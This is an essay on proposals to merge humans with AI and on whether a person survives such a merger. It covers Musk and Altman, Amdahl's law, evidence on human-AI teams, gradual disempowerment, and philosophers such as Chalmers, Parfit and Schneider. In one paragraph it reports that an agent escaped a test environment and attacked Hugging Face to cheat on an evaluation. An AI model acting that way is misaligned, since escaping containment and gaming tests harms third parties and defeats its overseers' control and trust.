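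Elon Musk has worried about the same outcome for longer. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes his post of August 2014, in which he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it increasingly probable. He founded Neuralink two years later. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said its long-term aim is a faster connection between people and AI. He said that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for people to finish a sentence, and that it would be "like talking to a tree" if the AI could communicate at terabits a second and people managed only bits.

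Musk hoped that implants might reach a megabit a second within about five years. By his own numbers, this would achieve little. An AI communicating at a terabit (a trillion bits) a second would still be a million times faster than the person, down from a trillion times faster.

He also suggested that people might matter as a "source of will", a more promising reason that doesn't depend on speed. In his account, our wants come from the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and drives such as hunger and sex, and the cleverer cortex spends most of its effort satisfying them. Phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and a powerful AI might simply be a better version of that layer.

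### What they have said since

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a post from June 2025, Altman still wrote that "the merge happens slowly", but he gave it a much smaller role. He expected some people to "plug in" to brain–computer interfaces and many to go on living much as before. His safety plan did not include brain links. It began with alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people collectively want in the long term. Companies should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. If people can align AI without merging with it, they don't need to merge for protection, and most of the 2017 argument no longer holds.

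Altman nevertheless continued to back the technology through Merge Labs, which he co-founded "in a personal capacity", according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). Musk likewise runs both an AI developer and Neuralink. Each man is helping to build AI while holding a stake in selling the technology that is supposed to help people keep up with it. Their argument could still be sound, but it deserves closer scrutiny because they stand to gain from it.

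Musk has become both more urgent and more resigned about AI. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports his forecast from July 2026, and *إيلون ماسك* (2026), from the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad, adds that he thinks people may lose control of the technology within ten years. By October he was saying that humanity's role as a bootloader could count as a success if it led to superintelligence spreading beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). He still warned about the dangers of AI, but someone who would count that outcome as a success has much less reason to get a brain implant to avoid it.

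In July 2026 both men also declared that the singularity had arrived. Musk was responding partly to an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who replied that the agent was pursuing a task people had given it and that OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson is right that the agent was not yet a rival species, but the incident was still a loss of control over a particular system, and a faster link to the researchers' brains would not obviously have prevented it.

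Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, so people will probably need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world. The surveillance and coercion are a serious concern, but they don't show that fusion would work. It would work only if the fused human contributed something.

### A slow step in a fast chain

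Suppose that a piece of work passes through several hands, some human and some mechanical, and each step has to wait for the one before. Let h be the share of the original working time that goes on steps a human keeps, and let machines do everything else s times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that cannot be split up limit how much extra processors can speed it up. If a person keeps one hour of a ten-hour job, the person's share, h, is 0.1. Machines that are 1,000 times faster finish the other nine hours' work in 32 seconds. The whole job then takes an hour and half a minute, which is about 9.9 times faster than before, and the person's work takes up 99% of that time.

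| Share of the work that humans keep | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| None | 1,000 |

Faster machines would barely help this firm. If they became a million times faster than people instead of a thousand, the overall speedup of the job would rise only from 9.9 times to 10, whereas removing the person would cut the time from an hour to 36 seconds. As machines get faster, a competitive firm gains more from removing the human step and less from any other change.

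Speeding people up, as a supporter of merger might propose in response, would narrow the gap with machines but not close it. An implant that made the person ten times faster would raise the speed-up from 9.9 to about 92, but a rival with no human step would still be about 11 times faster. To get within a factor of two of that rival, the person would have to work about 91 times faster than an ordinary human. If the machines then became a thousand times faster again, the person would have to be about 91,000 times faster. Implants also date quickly. According to Vance, Noland Arbaugh understood that being first meant getting the worst implant Neuralink would ever make.

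The calculation leaves out several things that favour people. One editor can supervise fifty machines, and total output is still enormous even though each job has to wait for the editor. Some work has to wait for crops to grow or patients to recover, and if a drug trial takes two years, the hour a doctor spends reading the results adds almost nothing to the total time. A person who catches a disastrous mistake is also worth waiting for. Whether it makes sense to remove the human therefore depends on whether the human still improves the work.

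### What people add to a machine

Chess players were among the first to test whether people could keep up with machines by working with them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could both consult a computer. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player. The result became a favourite example for people who expected humans and AI to be strongest together.

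Human-computer chess teams are a weaker example than they once were, because programs now play so well that a human partner has very little to correct. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and can take days over a move, nearly all games at the highest level end in draws. Perfect play probably leads to a draw anyway, so the results may not show everything a good partner might add. Still, the period in which a person made a visible difference lasted perhaps ten or twenty years.

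Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pooled 106 experiments across many tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The experiments compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

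The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. People seem to have been bad at judging when to overrule the AI. The combinations also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions. Vaccaro and her colleagues used experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the AI in them was weak by present standards. As AI improves, adding a person should make the results worse on more tasks.

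Two later trials with doctors point in that direction. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In 2025 the group reported a second trial, in which 92 doctors chose how to treat patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. Better practice had apparently stopped doctors from lowering GPT-4's score, but they still didn't raise it. However, written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, including getting a frightened patient to describe the symptoms.

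The best current evidence on the other side comes from software development at a company with strong reasons to automate. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October 2026, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. So people remained useful even at one of the most advanced laboratories. But the figure doesn't measure the hours people worked. If an engineer spends two minutes directing a change that used to take a day, the change still counts as one that needed a human, even though h has fallen below 1%. These engineers also contribute their judgement about what the code is for by typing instructions at a keyboard, without merging with a machine.

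### Bostrom's outsourced minds

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom described how competition could dismantle a merged being, one mental function at a time. He imagines a time when minds run on computers and engineers can separate them into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language. Modules that follow a common standard are more productive because they work well together, so the standard spreads. It then makes little sense to do your own arithmetic if a specialist module will do it better for a small fee. The same goes for language and planning, and eventually for running your own life, if an executive module can read your goals and manage your affairs better than you can.

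Some people would refuse to outsource their mental functions. Bostrom expects them to be less efficient, and in open competition they would slowly lose ground to those who outsourced more. The eventual result might be a network of excellent modules that no longer makes up a person. If consciousness depends on how a mind is organised, and the most efficient organisation lacks it, there could be a brilliant civilisation with no one in it whose welfare matters.

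Two of his assumptions are doubtful. Nobody knows whether a human mind can be divided into swappable modules, and consciousness may serve a function that any efficient mind would need. But the argument holds as long as the assumptions could be true, and it applies to implants as well as to uploads. A woman with an implant could let it handle her navigation, then her correspondence, then her investments. No step would seem like a mistake when she took it, and at first she could reverse each one.

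Bostrom also described a less extreme version, in which consciousness survives but enjoyment doesn't. Humans spend a lot of time on jokes, dancing, art and love, which may have helped their ancestors to leave descendants. In a future economy these activities might take up time and bring no advantage, and beings that worked without pause would outnumber the rest. He saw only one dependable remedy, a "singleton", meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a world government or an enforced treaty.

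### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole societies without uploads, implants or a rebellion by machines. It suggests that economies and governments serve people tolerably well both because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The protection that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

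If AI does most of the work, that need disappears. The closest existing example is a state that lives on oil revenue, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position, and if it also supported everyone with payments, it would gain power over citizens who once had power over it. Each remedy would weaken as the others declined. For example, voters might use the state to restrain companies, while companies used their growing wealth to influence both the state and the voters.

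Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people could be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what the economy is for. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Owning shares in AI companies may not be enough protection. The paper cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute, because many aristocrats kept their houses.

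The paper shows a weakness in the strategic case for merger, although merger isn't its subject. Institutions have looked after people because they needed them, so a merged human would be safe only while the human part was needed. Merging with a machine that can manage without people would not make them needed again.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held up well so far. It seems less safe to assume that people will keep giving up influence while they can still vote and see what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those who hold back lose out to competitors, an argument that is weaker if rules can restrain the competition.

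### Protecting the human share

Banning machines has worked well in chess. Programs have been unbeatable for years, but tournaments exclude them, and more people than ever watch grandmasters play. Altman relied on the same preference for humans in 2025, when he wrote that people are "hard-wired" to care about other people and don't care much about machines. People may keep paying for human teachers and musicians for that reason alone. Governments could go further and require a person to approve prison sentences or the use of weapons.

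Kulveit and colleagues list measures of this sort, including compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect them to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more burdensome a rule is, the more people gain by evading it, and in the ten-hour job a firm that broke the rule would finish 100 times faster than one that obeyed. The chess ban is easy to keep because little depends on how fast grandmasters think, but an army that waited for human approval might lose a war.

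Still, rich societies have long kept up expensive rules. Most ban child labour, and they make drug companies spend years on trials. These rules survive competition partly because governments can inspect factories and refuse imports. Rules about human oversight would need similar inspection in every major country. That is hard to arrange, but it depends more on diplomacy than on surgically merging people with machines.

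Another reply is that humans will be slow but can still steer the machines. A shipowner can send a ship across an ocean with one short message. Choosing one option out of a billion takes only 30 bits, or three seconds at the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour. Humans would then be Musk's "source of will" without the implant. This is the best answer to the calculation about slow steps, because a person who sets the goal once does not delay every step that follows.

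The person has to understand the options, and the machine has to obey. If an AI lists and explains the options, the choice may be largely the AI's. A faster link would not help much with either problem. People can steer an AI by talking if it reliably does what they want, and if it doesn't, a link would give it better access to their brains without giving them more control over it. The link would be most useful with an AI that tried to do what people wanted but kept misunderstanding them, since they could correct it sooner. Kulveit and colleagues propose another way to close the speed gap, which is to have AI delegates argue for a person's interests at machine speed. Delegates would also have to be trustworthy, but a person could dismiss one without surgery.

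### Russell's objection and Torres's

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake earlier. He would rather correct it by building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

People are still deciding whether to build machines that could dominate them, which weakens the argument that it is too late to do anything but merge. Some of those who recommend merging are also helping to build such machines. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped", then ended the same post by calling for worldwide coordination. If governments could coordinate a merger of eight billion people with their machines, they could presumably coordinate something simpler, such as slower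 development. *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that people tend to describe going beyond human limits both as a contest and as fate. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because nobody needs a strategy to reach an inevitable outcome.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, thinks that merging with machines would replace humanity, which is the outcome it is supposed to prevent. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres distinguishes technology that improves human life, such as cochlear implants, from technology meant to turn people into something else. Torres puts Altman's merge in the second group, because Altman has described uploading as the full version of the merge and has signed up with the company Nectome, hoping to have his brain uploaded after death.

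Torres agrees with Altman that the process has started, and sees it in students who let chatbots do their thinking. When Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used AI to write an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. This is weak evidence of how common the practice was, because many of them could have had the same few classmates in mind. Torres makes a better point about dependence, suggesting that if AI suddenly vanished, such students might experience it as "a serious if reversible form of brain damage". But the chatbots don't depend on the students, so this falls short of merger as defined here. It also leaves the students in a weaker position than both people who merge and people who abstain.

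Torres also asks who would own the computers that uploaded minds ran on, and predicts that a wealthy few would merge while everyone else was left behind, enslaved and then eliminated. Torres calls this Altman's "best-case scenario", which is unfair, because Altman's best case was a single team that looked after all its members. But Altman has never explained how everyone would get onto that team. If the strategic argument is right about how dangerous it is to be unmerged, a merger open only to those who could afford it would create that danger for everyone else.

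### How long a merged state could last

Merger theorists might point again to the mitochondrion, which has stayed inside complex cells for more than a billion years because most of them have no other way to do its work. *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (Karnkowska et al., 2016) describes an exception, a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* from the gut of a pet chinchilla. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy in other ways. Its ancestors had mitochondria but lost them after acquiring bacterial genes that took over the last essential job the mitochondria did.

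Substitutes of that kind are rare in nature because a cell has to acquire them by luck, but engineers look for them on purpose. They would try to automate whatever the human part of a merged being still did, such as judging a design or noticing an error, and a being that used the automated version would run faster. In open competition, merger is therefore more likely to be a stage on the way to succession than a stable outcome. That stage might be long. The chess players had a decade or two, and work that depends on knowing what people want could keep its human part for much longer.

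The stage could end without anyone dying. A merged population could outsource one function after another, as in Bostrom's account, until nothing human, or perhaps nothing conscious, was left in its members. This may amount to what Torres calls normative extinction.

A merger of humans and machines could last if the major powers enforced rules that kept people in charge, or if the machines were built to care about the people merged with them. But either arrangement could also protect people who had never merged, and they would not need surgery.

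## Whether a person survives a merger

Suppose surgeons gradually rebuild a woman's brain so that she can keep up with AI. She may survive with a better memory and a longer life. Or she may die along the way and leave behind someone else who has her memories. Her family could not tell which had happened by talking to the patient, who might behave the same way in both cases. The answer depends on what makes someone the same person over time, a question philosophers have argued about since John Locke took it up in the 1690s.

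### Being conscious and being the same person

David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an extract from his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", splits the patient's question into whether the resulting being would be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be it, and whether it would be her. A molecule-for-molecule twin would be conscious in just the way she is, but if somebody shot her, the twin's survival would not save her. So even if artificial brains can be conscious, it doesn't follow that anyone would survive by getting one.

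Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness needs living tissue. On biological theories it does, so a person whose brain became wholly artificial would have no experiences, however well the machine talked. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He grants that nobody can explain how a silicon chip could produce experience, but points out that nobody can explain how neurons do it either.

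In his main argument, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a woman's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. She behaves as she always has. Her consciousness could vanish at a single step, fade over many steps, or stay. If it vanished when one chip went in, surgeons could divide that step into smaller and smaller ones, until replacing a single neuron or less ended her consciousness entirely. If it faded, there might be a time when she saw only black and white while sincerely praising the colours of a sunset. She would be drastically wrong about her own experience even though nothing in her thinking had malfunctioned. Chalmers finds both results hard to believe and concludes that she would stay fully conscious.

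People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind through damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But their brains no longer process information normally, whereas the woman's chips do everything her neurons did. The argument is therefore a good one for exact replacement, if that is possible. It is weaker for an improved brain, because a chip that improved her memory would not behave as her neurons had.

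### Memory, body, brain and pattern

Psychological-continuity theories hold that a person survives as whoever inherits their mental life in the right way, which means the memories, intentions and character at each stage must cause those at the next. Locke's version relied on memory, and Thomas Reid found a problem with it. An old general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged at school, but the general has forgotten it. By the memory test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy. Later theorists also count indirect links. Slides from a University of Notre Dame course compare this to ancestry, in which a chain of parents connects people who never met.

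Animalism is the view that people are human animals. Eric Olson defends it in *An Argument for Animalism* (2003), though he admits that it is "deeply unpopular". He begins with the human animal that sits wherever a person sits. It has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If the person were something other than this animal, there would be two thinkers in the same place, and neither could tell which one it was. But animalism has an awkward implication for transplants. If surgeons moved a woman's cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another body, she would stay behind with a mostly empty skull while someone else woke up with her memories.

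Many people would rather say that she goes where her cerebrum goes. On the brain account, a person survives as long as enough of the same brain remains able to produce consciousness. Jeff McMahan defended a version of this account in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). The account agrees with common sense about transplants, but it makes survival depend on keeping a particular organ.

The roboticist Hans Moravec holds that a person's survival depends on no particular organ. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), he describes a person as the pattern and process going on in a head and body, and says "the rest is mere jelly". He compares a person to a message, which remains one message however many books it appears in. Kurzweil holds a similar view. In *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), an extract from his book *How to Create a Mind*, he likens people to a river that keeps its shape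 while the water flows through it. The pattern view is a psychological theory that sets hardly any conditions on how a person's mental life gets from one body to the next.

The obvious weakness in Moravec's comparison is that a person facing death seems to have more in common with one copy of a novel than with the novel itself. Burning that copy destroys it, even though the novel survives in other copies.

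Professional philosophers are divided on these questions. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys the traveller and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, 38% thought the traveller survived and 31% thought the traveller died. In a 2020 survey, 54% considered uploading death and 27% considered it survival.

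### Moravec's robot surgeon

Moravec published the best-known description of gradual replacement in *Mind Children* (1988) and adapted it in the article *After Life* (1989). In his account, the patient is awake, with only her skull anaesthetised. A robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on her brain, scans the top few millimetres and writes a program that imitates them. A computer beside her runs the program on the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts the program until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

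The patient then gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and send the program's signals to the rest of her brain. She presses and releases it a few times and notices no difference. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue and moves down to the next layer. Eventually her skull is empty. When the surgeon removes the hand, her body goes into spasms and dies, and after a moment of darkness she opens her eyes in a new body. Moravec says she never lost consciousness, or even her train of thought.

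She can use the button to catch a bad simulation but not to refute a biological theory of consciousness. If the program sends the same signals as the tissue, the rest of her brain will react in the same way, and she will report no difference even if part of her experience has gone. In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2019) proposes a similar way to test whether machines could be conscious, by putting chips into the parts of the brain that underlie experience and checking whether people notice a loss. With a perfect chip, Schneider's test has the same limit, unless Chalmers is right that someone whose mind works properly could not be so mistaken.

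An animalist would say that Moravec's patient dies exactly when her body does, and that the person in the new body would be somebody else, however smoothly the conversation continued.

### Kurzweil's "You 2"

Kurzweil describes two procedures with the same result. In one, a team scans a man's brain while he sleeps and uses the scan to run a mind in a durable artificial body. The new being, which Kurzweil calls You 2, wakes up pleased with its body, and the man's friends are happy with You 2. But if the team offers to dispose of the original man, he will probably refuse, because he is still there and is not having You 2's experiences. Kurzweil concludes that You 2 is conscious but a different person.

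In the other procedure, surgeons replace a small part of the man's brain with a device that works slightly better. He is plainly still himself, so he returns for more replacements until no part of the old brain is left. There were never two of him, and Kurzweil says he still exists. Yet he now has the same structure as You 2, in the same sort of material.

Kurzweil had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion. In his contribution to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he reasoned that a copy would not be him, and that gradual replacement "also means the end of me" because it ends with the equivalent of a copy. He then wondered whether his body's constant replacement of its own matter was already ending him. By 2012 he argued from the same fact that people would survive artificial replacement, since they survive the natural kind.

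Neither argument is sound as it stands. Two things can be exactly alike yet differ because of their histories, which is why a perfectly forged banknote is still a forgery. So ending up in the same condition as You 2 does not make the man a copy. The argument from nature is also weak. Kurzweil says that the molecules in neurons turn over within a month, but the DNA in most neurons stays for life. A neuron also remains the same living cell while its other molecules are replaced, whereas an implant replaces the whole cell.

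### One per cent a month

Chalmers defends gradual replacement more carefully. He imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. Dave₀ is Dave before the first operation, and Dave₁₀₀ is the wholly artificial being after the last.

1. At every step, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is true at every step, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀.
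3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀.

The inference that Dave survives the whole process because he survives each step relies on the logic of identity: if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who rejects the conclusion will therefore probably want to say that at least one step kills him. But surgeons could divide that step into smaller ones, and eventually replacing a single neuron would have to kill him. People lose neurons throughout their lives, so ordinary cell death could then kill someone without anybody noticing.

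In another version of Chalmers's argument, Dave stays awake while his neurons are replaced one at a time. Replacing one neuron does not interrupt his stream of consciousness, so the stream should continue unbroken through the whole process, and an unbroken stream seems to belong to a single person. Chalmers needs only the claim that an unbroken stream is enough for survival, which is compatible with people also surviving gaps in the stream, as dreamless sleep suggests they can.

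Chalmers then speeds up the operation. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, it is hard to see why he could not survive it over several hours or minutes. In the extreme case, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which amounts to destroying it and switching on a duplicate. Wiley and Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that it is a mistake to prefer gradual replacement.

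Chalmers is less sure, because the limit may be different. In a slow replacement the old and new parts work together for a time, and Dave may survive because of these intermediate stages. Most people think a ship is still the same ship if its owners replace its planks over many years, but that another ship built to the same plan is a new one. The intermediate stage of Dave's operation is a merger in the strict sense, so on this view he survives because he spent some time merged.

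### When the original is still alive

Chalmers counters this with a case in which a scanner copies Dave without harming him. BioDave has the original brain, and DigiDave runs on a computer. We naturally think that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and marriage. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. By this reasoning, a scan that destroys the brain kills the person and leaves a digital copy.

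Someone who believes in uploading might answer that Dave survives as whichever later being continues him most closely. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave were dead. This gives the desired answer, but it makes DigiDave's identity depend on what happens to someone else.

Another answer is that both of them are Dave. Then they must also be the same person as each other, although one may have a toothache while the other feels fine. Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes Kurzweil's suggestion in 2024 that one consciousness "may somehow encompass all copies", but he would need to explain why neither copy notices the other's pain. Moravec says that the two are one person at the moment of copying and become two as their experiences diverge. On his view, almost nothing would be lost if either copy were killed immediately, but killing one after a year would be murder. He calls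 a newly copied person's fear of being killed an "evolutionary hangover", though the person about to be killed would find that harder to accept than others would.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two new bodies, and that both patients wake up with his character and memories. They are two people, so they can't both be him. Yet if only one half had survived, most people would say that he had lived. It seems wrong to say that he died merely because both halves survived. As *What Matters in Survival* summarises his view, people should care about psychological continuity and connectedness, which usually accompany identity but can occur without it. Chalmers considers this the best reply available to believers in uploading.

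Parfit applied his view to a case in which a scanner sends a man's pattern to Mars, where a machine builds a replica, but also damages the man's heart. The man will die within days, and the replica will live for another forty years. Parfit held that being "destroyed and Replicated is about as good as ordinary survival". Parfit (1987) admitted that most people would regard the man's prospects as nearly as bad as ordinary death. His argument about the divided brain shows that strict identity can't be all that people should want, but it is less clear that the dying man should be nearly content because a replica on Mars has his memories.

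### Schneider's warning

In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider imagines a shop called the Center for Mind Design, which sells brain enhancements such as "Human Calculator", for extraordinary mathematical ability, and "Zen Garden", for the meditative states of a Zen master. She tells Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* about a bundle called "Merge", which would move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

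Schneider thinks this customer runs two risks. If chips cannot support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would turn her into what philosophers call a zombie, which acts like her but experiences nothing. If chips can support it, the changes may still make her a different person. The customer would have ended her life by buying an improvement, perhaps without anyone realising. Schneider also rejects the idea that a mind is a program. She argues in her book that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas a mind exists at a particular place and time and causes things to happen.

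A functionalist could answer the worry about zombies with Chalmers's argument. Schneider also asks, "At what point will you even be you?", but the lack of a clear answer does not show that anyone has died. A girl of four grows into a woman of forty with different beliefs, tastes and abilities, and nobody thinks that growing up killed her. Schneider could reply that the woman kept the same living brain, and that nobody yet knows whether a person needs to keep it to survive. Chalmers predicts that people will stop worrying once their friends have had the operation and seem well. He may be right about public opinion, but this would not show that the friends had survived, because a different person with their memories would seem equally well.

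Schneider's advice depends on how much a person has to lose. She would keep to slow, biological enhancements for safety, but told Horgan that she might try the chips if a brain tumour left her with a month to live. Even then, she would not count on an upload, because she thinks a scan could produce only a "doppelganger". Chalmers would also hesitate before a destructive scan, but he says he would happily replace his brain gradually if the biological one had become a handicap. They disagree more about how likely gradual replacement is to work than about what to do.

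### Parfit's Combined Spectrum and the heap

The Next Web (2019) reports that Schneider, drawing on Parfit, said a limit of 15% replacement would seem arbitrary, and so would 75%. Parfit studied this problem by imagining a range of operations. In the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace from 1% to 100% of a man's cells with exact duplicates and leave his psychology unchanged. In the Combined Spectrum, they also change his psychology, and at the far end the resulting person has the body and mind of Greta Garbo at thirty. MIT OpenCourseWare notes quote Parfit as saying it "could not be clearer" that this person would not be him.

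Neighbouring operations in the Combined Spectrum differ by very little. If such a small difference could never determine whether the man survives, he would have to survive as Garbo, which is absurd. So either there is a sharp boundary, where a few more cells and one more memory make the difference, or there is no definite answer to whether he survives some of the operations in the middle. Parfit chose the second view. Bernard Williams had thought it impossible, because a man who expects pain tomorrow surely either will or won't be the one who feels it. Pomona College's *Parfit’s combined spectrum* describes readers who agree with Williams but can't say where Parfit goes wrong.

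Chalmers's argument about Dave has the same form as the heap paradox. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so repeating the step seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Something must be wrong with arguments of this form. Chalmers acknowledges this, and allows that someone could treat survival as a matter of degree. He replies that the everyday replacement of matter in the brain might then be gradually killing people too.

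Whether the paradox defeats his argument depends on what survival requires. If it requires the right mental life, Dave loses nothing at any of the hundred steps, so he survives. If it requires the original living brain, each step removes 1% of what he needs. Someone who holds the brain account can accept that losing a single neuron never kills Dave and still say that he is gone by month 100, with a period in between when there is no definite answer. Natural turnover doesn't threaten this view, because the cells stay alive. The argument therefore works only for people who already think that psychology is what matters.

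Kurzweil's patients have a weaker claim to survival than Dave, because each operation improves them, changing the mind as well as the material. A long merger is therefore more like Parfit's Combined Spectrum, except that it takes place over many years. In Parfit's terms, two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. They are continuous if chains of strong connectedness join them. Suppose a woman who chooses to merge keeps 99% of her memories, plans and traits each year and replaces the rest. After 50 years she has about 60% of the originals, and after 300 years about 5%. A psychological theorist may still count her as the same person, because she is continuous with her earlier self throughout.

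Parfit thought connectedness was the more important of the two. On that view, the woman has good reason to care about the being she will become next year and much less reason to care about the one three centuries later. Living for 300 years without any surgery might have a similar effect. Anthony Brueckner raised a technical difficulty that Parfit (1993) discusses. Parfit seemed to assume that identity matters in order to show that it can be indefinite, and then to use that conclusion to show that identity is not what matters. Brueckner suggested that Parfit could avoid the circularity by assuming that identity matters and deriving an absurdity.

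### Adding an AI to an intact brain

The merger Kurzweil forecasts for 2045 would add virtual neurons in the cloud without removing any natural ones. On the day of the operation, a woman would keep her body, brain and memories, so she would survive by any of these accounts. It is harder to say whether the AI would ever become part of her and, if it did, whether it might come to outweigh the rest of her.

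In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a test for whether something outside the body is part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while another person, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, he already believes the museum is at that address before he looks it up. The notebook counts as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily get at the information, and trusts it automatically. They were less certain whether he must also have consciously accepted the information in the past. They also thought the notebook was part of Otto himself, so damaging it could amount to harming him.

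Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that being closely connected to a mind does not make an object part of one. An artificial kidney, for example, keeps its user able to think but does no thinking itself. An AI is a better candidate than a notebook because it can reason as well as store information. But it does badly on the fourth feature, past acceptance, because its reasoning produces conclusions that its user has never considered, whereas Otto wrote his own entries. If past acceptance isn't necessary, a woman who believes all of her AI's conclusions meets the test more fully than one who checks them, even though the one who checks has more control over her own mind. A belief may therefore count as hers under the test even if she had little to do with forming it.

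A better way to judge whether the woman's brain or her AI outweighs the other is to ask what each could do if they were separated. Computing power is a poor measure, since some of the computing may not be her thinking. At first, losing the AI would inconvenience her, and the AI without her would not be any particular person. Later, neither might be able to carry on her life alone, which would make this a merger. Eventually the AI might be able to keep her promises, recognise her friends and pursue her aims by itself, while her brain could not. The AI would then outweigh her brain, though no exact date would separate this stage from the one before.

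Moravec described a merger that could go this far. Surgeons cut the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the patient's brain and connect the cut ends to a computer. At first the computer only passes messages between the halves and monitors them. It learns to think as they do, starts to insert messages of its own, and takes over functions as the brain declines with age. On a psychological view, the patient may outlive her brain, as long as what the computer learned was really hers. An animalist would say that she dies with her body. If someone disconnected the computer while the brain was still healthy, there might be two candidates for being her, as there were for being Dave.

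Adding to a person's mind can also leave the person alive but powerless. If a million newcomers move to a town of a thousand people, the original residents are all still there, but they will probably never win another vote. Similarly, if a woman merged with an AI that supplied nearly all of the combined being's thoughts and decisions, she might survive as a small part of it.

### The implant, replacement and upload cases

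The table applies the four accounts to a person who is alive when the change begins. It assumes that the resulting being is conscious.

| Account | Implant case | Replacement case | Upload case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Survives if the changes are gradual | Survives | Disputed |
| Living body | Survives | Probably survives | Dies |
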